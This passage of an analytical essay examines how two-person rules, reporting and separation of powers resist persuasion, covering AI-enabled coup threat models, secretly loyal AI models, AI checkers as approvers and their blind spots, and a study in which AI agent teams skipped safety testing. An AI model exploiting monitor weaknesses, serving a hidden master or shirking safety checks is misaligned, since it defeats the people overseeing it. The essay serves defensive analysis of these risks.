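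That comparison assumes that recruits stay willing. In the experiments on political opinions, only about 40 percent of the change remained a month later. If, by loose analogy, each recruit had a 40 percent chance of staying willing from one month to the next, the chance that 20 monthly reshuffles would ever pair two willing recruits would be only about 12 percent. A human recruiter would struggle to keep five officers committed for 20 months, but a chatbot could talk to each of them every day.

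The persuader also has to know when two of its recruits are on the same team, which is a reason to keep rosters secret and announce them late. The pairing has to be random, because if officers can swap shifts, recruits can get onto the same team long before the twentieth reshuffle.

### One report from a hundred people

A persuader needs two people in the same pair, whereas the defenders need only one report, from anyone. If each person approached has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, 100 approaches produce at least one report

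1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent

of the time. This is the defenders' main advantage. AI makes each approach cheaper, but it doesn't make each approach safer, so a persuader who uses that cheapness to contact more people also runs a greater risk of exposure. With independent partners, 100 approaches yield two reports on average and only one-eighth of a fully won pair.

The value of a report depends on what the unit does with it. Suppose that the persuader works through the pairs one at a time, that only people who refuse make reports, and that the first report ends the campaign, because the commander warns everyone and suspends sensitive work. The chance that the persuader gets a fully won pair before that happens is:

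| Chance that each approach leads to a report | Partners independent | Partner's chance rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 72% |
| 2% | 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 1% | 12% |

Raising the reporting rate to 10 percent would give a unit of close friends about the same protection as a unit of independent strangers who never report anything. Getting one person in ten to report an odd conversation is probably easier than preventing friendships within a unit.

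Research on fraudulent emails supports relying on many imperfect reporters. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-term study in which researchers sent employees simulated phishing emails, found that more than 60 percent of the people who reported emails were right at least 80 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that very high accuracy isn't crucial, but that reports have to come quickly because many campaigns are short. Some employees were overcautious, and in 13 percent of the reports of simulated attacks they claimed to have opened the link or attachment when they hadn't. A friendly conversation that turns to politics in its fifth week differs from a fraudulent email because it doesn't give the employee a single suspicious item to forward with a click.

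People who have already given in are much less likely to expose the campaign. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, models secrets that a group of participants tries to keep. If N people know the secret and each has a probability p of leaking it per year, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, including the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed and the FBI's unsound forensic work. The highest of the three estimates was about 1 in 4,000 per person per year. At that rate, a conspiracy of five officers would have about a 1 in 800 chance of leaking in a year. The estimates are deliberately low, since Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing the secret. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, defenders couldn't count on the five to give themselves away, so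 protection has to come from the 95 who said no.

### When reporting stops working

Reports are useless if they arrive after the act. A human recruiter would need months to approach 100 people, but an AI system could contact them all in one afternoon and ask its recruits to act that evening. The persuader's odds would then be those in the top row of the table, unless somebody reports the contact and a commander responds within hours.

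The 87 percent figure also assumes that people decide independently whether to report. If a false story is so convincing that nobody recognizes it as an attack, or if all 100 people have heard that the reporting office is part of the danger, they all stay silent for the same reason. In the extreme case, where either everyone sees through the story or no one does, the chance of any report falls from 87 percent to 2 percent.

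A persuader can also lower the risk of being reported by approaching fewer people. Ten approaches lead to a report only 18 percent of the time. But if those ten people form five pairs, the persuader wins over both members of at least one pair just 1 percent of the time when partners are independent and 12 percent when they are dependent. A small campaign is worthwhile only if the persuader can pick unusually receptive people, and identifying them usually requires talking to them.

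Reporting works worst when the person receiving the reports is compromised. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate have long protected democracy, and that autocrats could use AI surveillance to root them out. Insider-threat programs use much the same tools. Software that finds a disgruntled clerk copying files can also find a clerk who is about to tell a journalist about a minister's illegal order. Wider monitoring therefore protects an organization better against compromised subordinates but worse against a compromised leader, so a designer has to decide which is the greater danger.

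### Legislatures, courts and voters

Missile officers aren't supposed to let strangers influence how they do their jobs, so any outsider who tries is suspicious. Legislators, however, are supposed to listen to outsiders, so no parliament could treat every attempt to persuade its members as an attack. A senator who changes her vote after hearing a good argument has done her job well, even if an AI system supplied the argument.

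If 45 members of a 100-member chamber favor a bill that needs 51 votes, a persuader must win over six of the 55 opponents. With an independent 5 percent chance of persuading each one, it succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If 49 members already favor the bill, it needs only two more and succeeds 73 percent of the time. The previous election may therefore matter more than the persuader's skill, as it did for South Korea's martial law vote.

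Party discipline makes legislators' decisions less independent, as friendship does for members of a missile crew. Suppose that the 55 opponents belong to five factions of 11, each of which follows its leader, and that the persuader has a 5 percent chance of winning over each leader. Starting from 45 votes, its chance of getting a majority is 23 percent, compared with 6 percent if it had the same chance with each opponent independently. It also has to approach only five people instead of 55, so fewer people can report it.

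Legislators can report an approach that involves a false identity, a hidden sponsor or a payment. In November 2025 the British security service MI5 warned members of Parliament that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn profiles for "outreach at scale" on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, according to the Associated Press (2025). MI5 named two profiles. PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* adds that the recruiters had also approached parliamentary staff, economists, think tank consultants and government officials. The Chinese embassy called the allegations fabricated. MI5 could issue the alert because, on its account, the recruiters hid whom they worked for. It would have had nothing to warn about if they had openly argued for closer relations with China.

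Courts are closer to the missile crew. Lawyers are allowed to try to persuade a judge in open proceedings, where the other side can answer, but in most legal systems a private message about a pending case is improper whatever its merits, so a judge can report one without deciding whether its argument is sound. Being able to talk to thousands of people also helps little against three particular judges. If a persuader had an independent 5 percent chance of winning over each judge, it would win over at least two of the three less than 1 percent of the time. A shared source of error, such as an AI research tool that all three judges use, would raise that figure even if nobody contacted them.

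Elections suit a persuader with many targets best, because it can contact millions of voters and nobody has a duty to report it. If 1 percent of voters switch from one side to the other, the margin changes by two percentage points, which is only enough to decide a close election. Rival parties and citizens can use the same technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) argues that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps people organize, resist and expose corruption. Winning an election with better arguments is compatible with the separation of powers. The danger is that one hidden party might fake the independent opinions of thousands of people, as someone apparently did on a small scale to the maintainer of xz.

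### Replacing the people a coup needs

All these calculations assume that a would-be ruler has to win people over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this may stop being true. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview about the paper, starts with coups staged without AI. Even a president or a general has needed soldiers to hold buildings, officials to carry out decrees and technicians to keep things running, and those people can refuse, stall or reveal the plot. If AI systems could do their work, a plotter would no longer need their consent.

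The effect on secrecy and resistance follows from the reporting formula. Suppose each person a plotter needs has a 2 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance of at least one such refusal is 98 percent if the plot needs 200 people, but only about 10 percent if it needs five.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could come about:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that obey that leader personally, in jobs where human staff would have owed their loyalty to the law or the institution.
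- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps build an AI system could train it to serve a hidden master. If governments and armies then adopted the system, that person would have compromised insiders in all of them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep for themselves AI systems that are far better than anyone else's at military planning, hacking or persuasion.

Secret loyalty in an AI model resembles the older problem of a compromised insider, except that all copies of the model are compromised together. If 100 approvers are copies of one model, an attacker with a 5 percent chance of corrupting the model has only a 5 percent chance of corrupting any of them. That is lower than the 12 percent chance of corrupting both people in at least one of 50 human pairs. But in that 5 percent of cases the attacker corrupts all 100 copies, and none is left to report it. An attacker who can keep trying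 different inputs on the model also needs to succeed only once.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, likewise argues that an AI-enabled coup could need far fewer conspirators than a traditional one. It also considers how a company might gain such power without planning to, if a government came to depend on its systems for critical operations. The paper notes that an insider or outsider who got hold of such a system could misuse it too. Staff at AI companies therefore now have the kind of access that reliability programs were designed for.

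In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Those are large assumptions, and Torges says the figures rest on intuition. The ranking of routes is more useful than the total. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own governments could see them becoming too powerful and stop them. One of the two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company, in which two institutions that might have checked each other cooperate instead, much as a two-person rule fails when both people have been won over.

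### The case that institutions will hold

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that human and organizational change will limit the speed of its effects more than the technology will. They describe existing institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Their argument is about AI's effects in general, but it applies directly to coups. If armies and ministries take many years to replace their people with AI, a plotter will still need those people, and legislatures will have time to write rules for the AI systems.

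Slow adoption is plausible for armed forces. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, points out in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that the US military has more than two million troops, and that most of its equipment is physically secured, needs people to operate it and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons, and says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it even if they controlled the whole internet. The Defense Department still used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command and control systems until 2019.

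Steckler argues against the idea that an AI system could seize power by itself. The argument is weaker against a human leader, who could order the army to automate. A coup also doesn't need two million troops. The attempt to seal off South Korea's National Assembly involved only a little over 2,000 police officers and soldiers. A government could replace a force of that size long before it had modernized the rest of its army.

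The plotter faces another difficulty even if adoption is fast. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a summary of an article written with Bruce Schneier, Gunitsky (2026) argues that a ruler who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it. Their work is too technical for the ruler to check, so they could delay a warning or change what the ruler sees without anyone in the palace noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guards who came to sell the throne.

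Gunitsky's examples suggest that rulers know about the problem. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia gave technology workers subsidized mortgages and deferments from conscription to keep them from leaving. Most autocracies would also have to rent the best systems from abroad. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer until the end of the month. A government that depended on those models would have had no say in the decision.

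Officials can also fight back before they lose their jobs. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began abandoning it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. This is good evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' view of organizational change, although here the resistance protected some corrupt officials.

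Both sides could be right about different periods. Davidson and colleagues describe what would become possible once AI systems could do most of this work, and Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to expect a long delay before institutions hand it over. In practice, they disagree about how governments should use the delay. According to the coup argument, replacing soldiers with machines, even in an orderly way, would remove the check that reluctant soldiers provided in South Korea, unless somebody built an equivalent into the machines. Institutions that withstand sudden shocks can still lose this check gradually, through procurement decisions that seem sensible.

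The engineers are a weaker check than the soldiers they replace. A handful of people are easier to pay, watch and select for loyalty than thousands, and by the formula they are much less likely to include someone who refuses. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* describes a different risk for the plotter, who would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. That risk should deter a cautious plotter, but not everyone who attempts a coup is cautious.

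### Which safeguard fails first

When a persuader works on certified staff, the personnel reliability program almost necessarily fails before the two-person rule does. The program has failed once it keeps one person who has gone over to the persuader, while persuasion can defeat the two-person rule only if the program keeps two such people in the same pair. The exception is a false emergency that deceives both partners at once, which defeats the two-person rule without any mistake by the program.

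The two-person rule fails next if reports come too late and either the partners are strongly dependent or the persuader can keep its recruits committed through many roster changes. In the example, the rule holds about 95 percent of the time when partners are independent and reports are prompt.

The separation of powers lasts longest when a plan needs the open consent of people with different supporters and distant views. It fails soonest, before anyone has approached an officer, when one official has sole authority or AI systems have replaced the people who could have refused. Suppose a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons is as persuadable as one of the 100 officers. The persuader has a 5 percent chance of winning over the president. It has the same chance of winning over both members of at least one pair in the unit if partners are independent and 2 percent of approaches lead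 to a report. If 10 percent lead to a report, its chance with the unit falls to about 1 percent, while its chance with the president stays at 5 percent.

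## Making approvers more independent

Giving a second official a veto over a president's order adds little protection if the same story convinces both of them. A designer needs approvers who are unlikely to fail together, which usually makes the process slower, more expensive or less convenient. One unusually well-documented attempt to do this protects a cryptographic key that much of the internet relies on.

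### The internet's root signing key

The Domain Name System is the directory computers use to turn a name, such as that of a bank's website, into a numerical address. Digital signatures let a computer detect forged entries, and each level of the directory authenticates the keys of the level below. The *root key signing key* is at the top. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages it through a service called IANA. Verisign, a separate company, signs the top level of the directory with its own keys, which ICANN must sign with the root key every three months.

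The root key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. *Signing the root in public* (2025), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, explains that these devices are never connected to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them. To use the key, people must meet at one of the sites for a *key ceremony*.

| Who | What they hold | How many must take part |
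|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers, seven for each site | Keys to deposit boxes at the site, which contain the cards that activate the device | Three of seven |
| Safe controllers | Access to the two safes, one with the cards and one with the device | Two |
| Recovery share holders, seven in all | Cards that together can unlock the backups after a disaster | Five of seven |

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars anyone affiliated with ICANN or Verisign from serving as a crypto officer or share holder. Three officers must stay in the room while the device is active. The policy prints the PIN shared by all the officers' cards, so the protection comes from where the cards are and who is present. A thief who stole three officers' box keys would still have to get into the site and through both safes.

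Root KSK ceremonies happen four times a year, according to slides by Ondřej Filip, and one in May 2022 took 14 people six hours. Anyone can watch, and IANA's page for the February 2025 ceremony, *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, has a recording of the live broadcast and separate audit footage. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page links to scripts, logs, photographs and outside auditors' reports.

### Separate information and separate channels

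To keep approvers from being deceived together, as they were at Bybit, a designer should first give them different sources of information. In a payments office, one approver could work from the request while the other looked up the supplier's account number in the signed contract. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends something similar for software, with the security team keeping a protected reference copy of every program that guards an AI model and frequently comparing the running programs with it. Someone has to maintain the second source, and many mismatches will be innocent mistakes.

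The next step is to confirm the request through a channel that the requester did not supply. Verisign prepares its file of keys for signing a month or two before each ceremony, according to CircleID (2023). ICANN must then verify the keys, either by tracing them back to the previous set or by having known Verisign representatives vouch for them separately. A forger who replaced the file would also have to defeat that check. Arup's employee could have had the same protection by calling headquarters on a number from the company directory. Confirming requests this way slows the process, and someone must keep the contact list current and guard it against tampering. It also can't help if the real requester is working for an attacker.

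### Delay

A delay gives people time to discover a lie. IANA plans ceremonies with at least 30 days' notice. Even for an emergency ceremony, IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* puts the expected notice at 48 to 72 hours. An attacker who invented the emergency would have to keep up the story for two or three days, while officers traveled to the site and talked to other people.

ICANN can wait because it signs in advance. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, but one ceremony can produce a series of them extending up to 180 days ahead. Other organizations can also make room for delays. For example, a company that keeps a small account for urgent bills can make every large transfer wait a day.

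A missile crew under attack and a nurse whose patient is in cardiac arrest can't wait. But if emergencies are exempt from the wait, people can claim false ones to avoid it. It is therefore often better to let any one person stop an act immediately but make everyone wait to start one. This arrangement fails only when stopping the act is dangerous.

### Outsiders, foreigners and strangers

Approvers who work together are less independent because they share a boss, a culture and often a source of news. ICANN reduces this dependence by using volunteers from other organizations. The volunteers travel to the sites once or twice a year, and some need visas to do so. They also undergo background checks every five years and must be ready to fly at short notice. Few organizations could ask this of people who approve something every day.

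The volunteers are still not fully independent. They come from the same technical community, so an expert they all respect could mislead them all. Both sites are also in the same country, whose government could close both. Approvers from rival countries would be harder to persuade with a single argument, but they might refuse a legitimate request for political reasons.

Keeping approvers' identities secret makes them harder for a persuader to find. ICANN instead publishes its volunteers' names, because the ceremony is meant to earn the public's trust. An organization that doesn't need public trust for each decision could draw its approvers at random shortly before they are needed. If an outsider has won over two people in a pool of 20 and the organization draws two, the chance of drawing both is 1 in 190. But an attacker who can keep submitting requests gets many draws, as with the rotation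 of crews, so a refusal should trigger an inquiry, not just another draw. Secrecy also shields incompetent approvers from outside criticism, and it does little against an insider who knows everyone in the pool.

### Protected reports and unannounced tests

None of these measures helps much if an approver who senses something wrong stays silent. Root-key officers must immediately report anything that may have compromised their box keys. RAND says reporting a lost device should be "very easy and blameless". The AI company Anthropic has a reporting and anti-retaliation policy, updated in early 2026, that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to the change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). An informal question suits people who are uneasy but not ready to accuse anyone. Easy reporting also means that investigators spend much of their time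 on false alarms, some of which will embarrass innocent people.

Tests are the only direct way to find out whether approvers refuse bad requests. RAND recommends giving outside testers real employee credentials, so that they can act as insiders, and staging suspicious approaches to see whether staff report them. As few people as possible should know about a test beforehand, but someone must be able to halt it before it does harm. Staff may resent the deception, and they may respond too casually to a real attack if they suspect it is a drill. Managers may also overestimate what a modest number of tests can prove. If an approver refuses all 20 planted requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

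### Choosing k and n

Once the approvers are as independent as a designer can make them, the designer must decide how many to appoint (n) and how many must consent (k). Misuse requires at least k compromised people. A necessary act fails if more than n − k people are unavailable. If each person is compromised with probability c and, separately, unavailable with probability u, then

P(misuse) = Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

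P(blockage) = Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − k + 1 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The next table sets both probabilities at 5 percent, an invented figure. Its last column supposes that one percentage point of the 5 percent risk of compromise comes from a single cause that would win over everybody, such as a perfect forgery.

| Rule | Misuse | Blockage | Misuse with a shared cause |
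|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 1.16% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% | 1.20% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% | 1.00% |

Adding a third person to a pair, while still requiring only two consents, nearly triples the risk of misuse but cuts the risk of blockage by more than nine-tenths. Requiring three consents from a group of five makes both risks lower than under either of those arrangements, but it means finding, vetting and supervising five people.

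The last two rows show the rules for the root key. Signing has to happen every quarter, so ICANN accepts a lower threshold of three and relies on the safes, staff and witnesses to make misuse harder than it appears from the table. Recovering the key from backups should almost never be necessary, and whoever did it could rebuild the key elsewhere, so a threshold of five makes sense.

Dependence between approvers can erase these gains. With the shared cause, requiring three of five approvers instead of two of two reduces the chance of misuse only from 1.16 to 1.06 percent. Five approvers who might all believe the same forgery are about four times as likely to permit misuse as two independent approvers.

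People can also become unavailable together. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA amended its policy so that ICANN could make extra signatures further ahead if it feared it couldn't hold later ceremonies on time. ICANN withholds those signatures until closer to when they are needed, and both ICANN's side and Verisign must agree to the arrangement.

The blockage column also assumes that compromised people never refuse a valid request. If they always refused, each person would fail to approve one 9.75 percent of the time, and the risk of blockage under a three-of-five rule would rise from 0.12 to 0.8 percent. An organization that fears sabotage by refusal as much as misuse needs a larger pool of approvers than the simple calculation implies.

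### Two-party authorization at AI companies

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions, which makes them the most valuable thing many AI companies own. RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security for weights. The third is the first that aims to stop insiders, and it includes these rules:

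- At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, with no way around the requirement.
- Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights.
- No more than 20 people may be able to make copies, and no more than 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.
- Nobody has permanent access, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect.

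The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests easing the conflict by physically limiting how much data can leave the system. Researchers could run any code they like on the weights, but the system would release less than 1 percent of the weights' total size per year, which would make stealing a model impractically slow. This limit would hold even if a persuader had won over both approvers, provided they couldn't switch it off.

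Anthropic said in an early statement on securing advanced models that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems, and that anyone who needs access should ask a coworker for it, give a reason and receive it for a limited time. By May 2025, the company had listed two-party authorization among the protections for its more dangerous models. In its Risk Report of February 2026, it said that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights.

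Anthropic concedes in the same report that these protections aren't designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The second employee approves requests from these same people. The rule should make a theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop them. In May 2025 the company widened this exclusion, which had explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

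Anthropic has since published a roadmap, last revised in October 2026. By January 1, 2027, the company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. It plans to strengthen its internal systems more broadly by July 2027. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company also recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including chief executives. Requiring a second employee's approval won't provide that protection if the chief executive can dismiss that employee, for the reason Madison gave about officeholders who depend on one another.

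Two-party authorization works for model weights because copying them is a definite act on a particular file, but it can't protect everything a company knows. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable research idea may pass to an outsider in a brief conversation, which gives a second person nothing to approve.

### An AI system as one approver

An AI system has no debts and no family to threaten, and it can read the thousandth request as closely as the first. Its weaknesses also differ from a human approver's, so the two may be less likely to fail together than two old friends. But the same forged document could fool both. The human may also stop reading requests once the AI has approved them, and an attacker with a copy of the model can privately try thousands of wordings until one succeeds.

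Anthropic already uses AI to check the actions of AI agents, though mostly after they happen. According to its February report, a version of Claude reviewed at least 10 percent of coding agents' file changes and commands for more than 90 percent of the company's employees. It flagged around 10,000 cases a week. A second version of Claude removed common false alarms and summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

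In the largest of four small tests, the checker caught 91 percent of 187 staged attacks, which is probably better than a bored human reviewer would do. But Anthropic hadn't tested the filter that discards false alarms, and a harmful act at the end of a session might have had only a 1 in 10 chance of review. The checker and the agents were also all versions of Claude, so they could share a blind spot acquired in similar training.

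A designer should count all copies of a model as one approver. Suppose a two-of-three rule uses one person and two copies of the same model, and each fails 5 percent of the time. If the copies always fail together, the chance of misuse is 5 percent, compared with 0.73 percent for three independent approvers. The safest role for an AI system is to hold a veto on top of the required human consents. It can block a harmful act that the humans missed, but an attacker who corrupts it still needs all of those consents. However, its false alarms will hold up legitimate work.

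### Shirking in teams of AI agents

Copies of a model can also each leave a problem for the others to handle. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the finished software showed which goal the agents had favored.

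Software from teams usually caught fewer of the sick patients. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 35 or 36 points for two others, but no more than about 5 points for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a company can't assume that a team will be safe because its model is more capable or behaves well alone.

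On the sepsis task, teams differed from single agents mostly because of diffusion of responsibility, the equivalent of social shirking among guards. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference. The link was weaker on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried obvious remedies, including giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another and having the manager review everything. None of these consistently closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either.

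The most effective remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it brought teams within a few points of that level for every model but one. An independent ethics lead had a similar benefit when teams wrote consulting proposals.

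These agents were all trying to cooperate and nobody was deceiving them, so the experiments can't show how a team would cope with an attacker. The experiments also covered only Claude models. But they are a good reason to make one named approver responsible for the whole outcome instead of asking several to "check for safety". That approver should be able to stop an action but not carry it out alone, because a safety lead who can change anything would be the ideal insider for an attacker to compromise.

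### When the rule exists only on paper

A rule can remain in force for years after people stop applying it. Managers can look for four signs of this in records most organizations already keep.

An approval rate close to 100 percent may mean that requesters only ask for reasonable things, or that nobody reads the requests. An organization can find out which by planting bad requests, since an attentive approver will refuse most of them.

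Approval times can show whether approvers read requests. If a request takes three minutes to read but is usually approved in eight seconds, the approver isn't reading it. Disciplining the approver may not help, because the usual cause is too many requests. Blockchain News reports that repeated permission requests from AI agents become "meaningless rubber-stamps", and that Anthropic's coding tool now lets users review a whole plan at the start instead of approving each step. Fewer decisions leave more time for each, but the person who approves a plan may not notice when the agent departs from it.

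Routine exceptions are harder to see because each one has a good reason. The root-key policy requires a committee to approve and record every deviation, which lets auditors count them. A designer can also give every exception an end date. Without end dates, gaps in other safeguards can become surprisingly large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a large lapse in a safeguard that Anthropic considered important.

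Finally, managers should ask who knew about the last test beforehand, because the guards at Y-12 earned their outstanding ratings with advance notice. If approvers do well in announced tests and badly in surprise ones, only the surprise results are evidence of how they work on an ordinary day.
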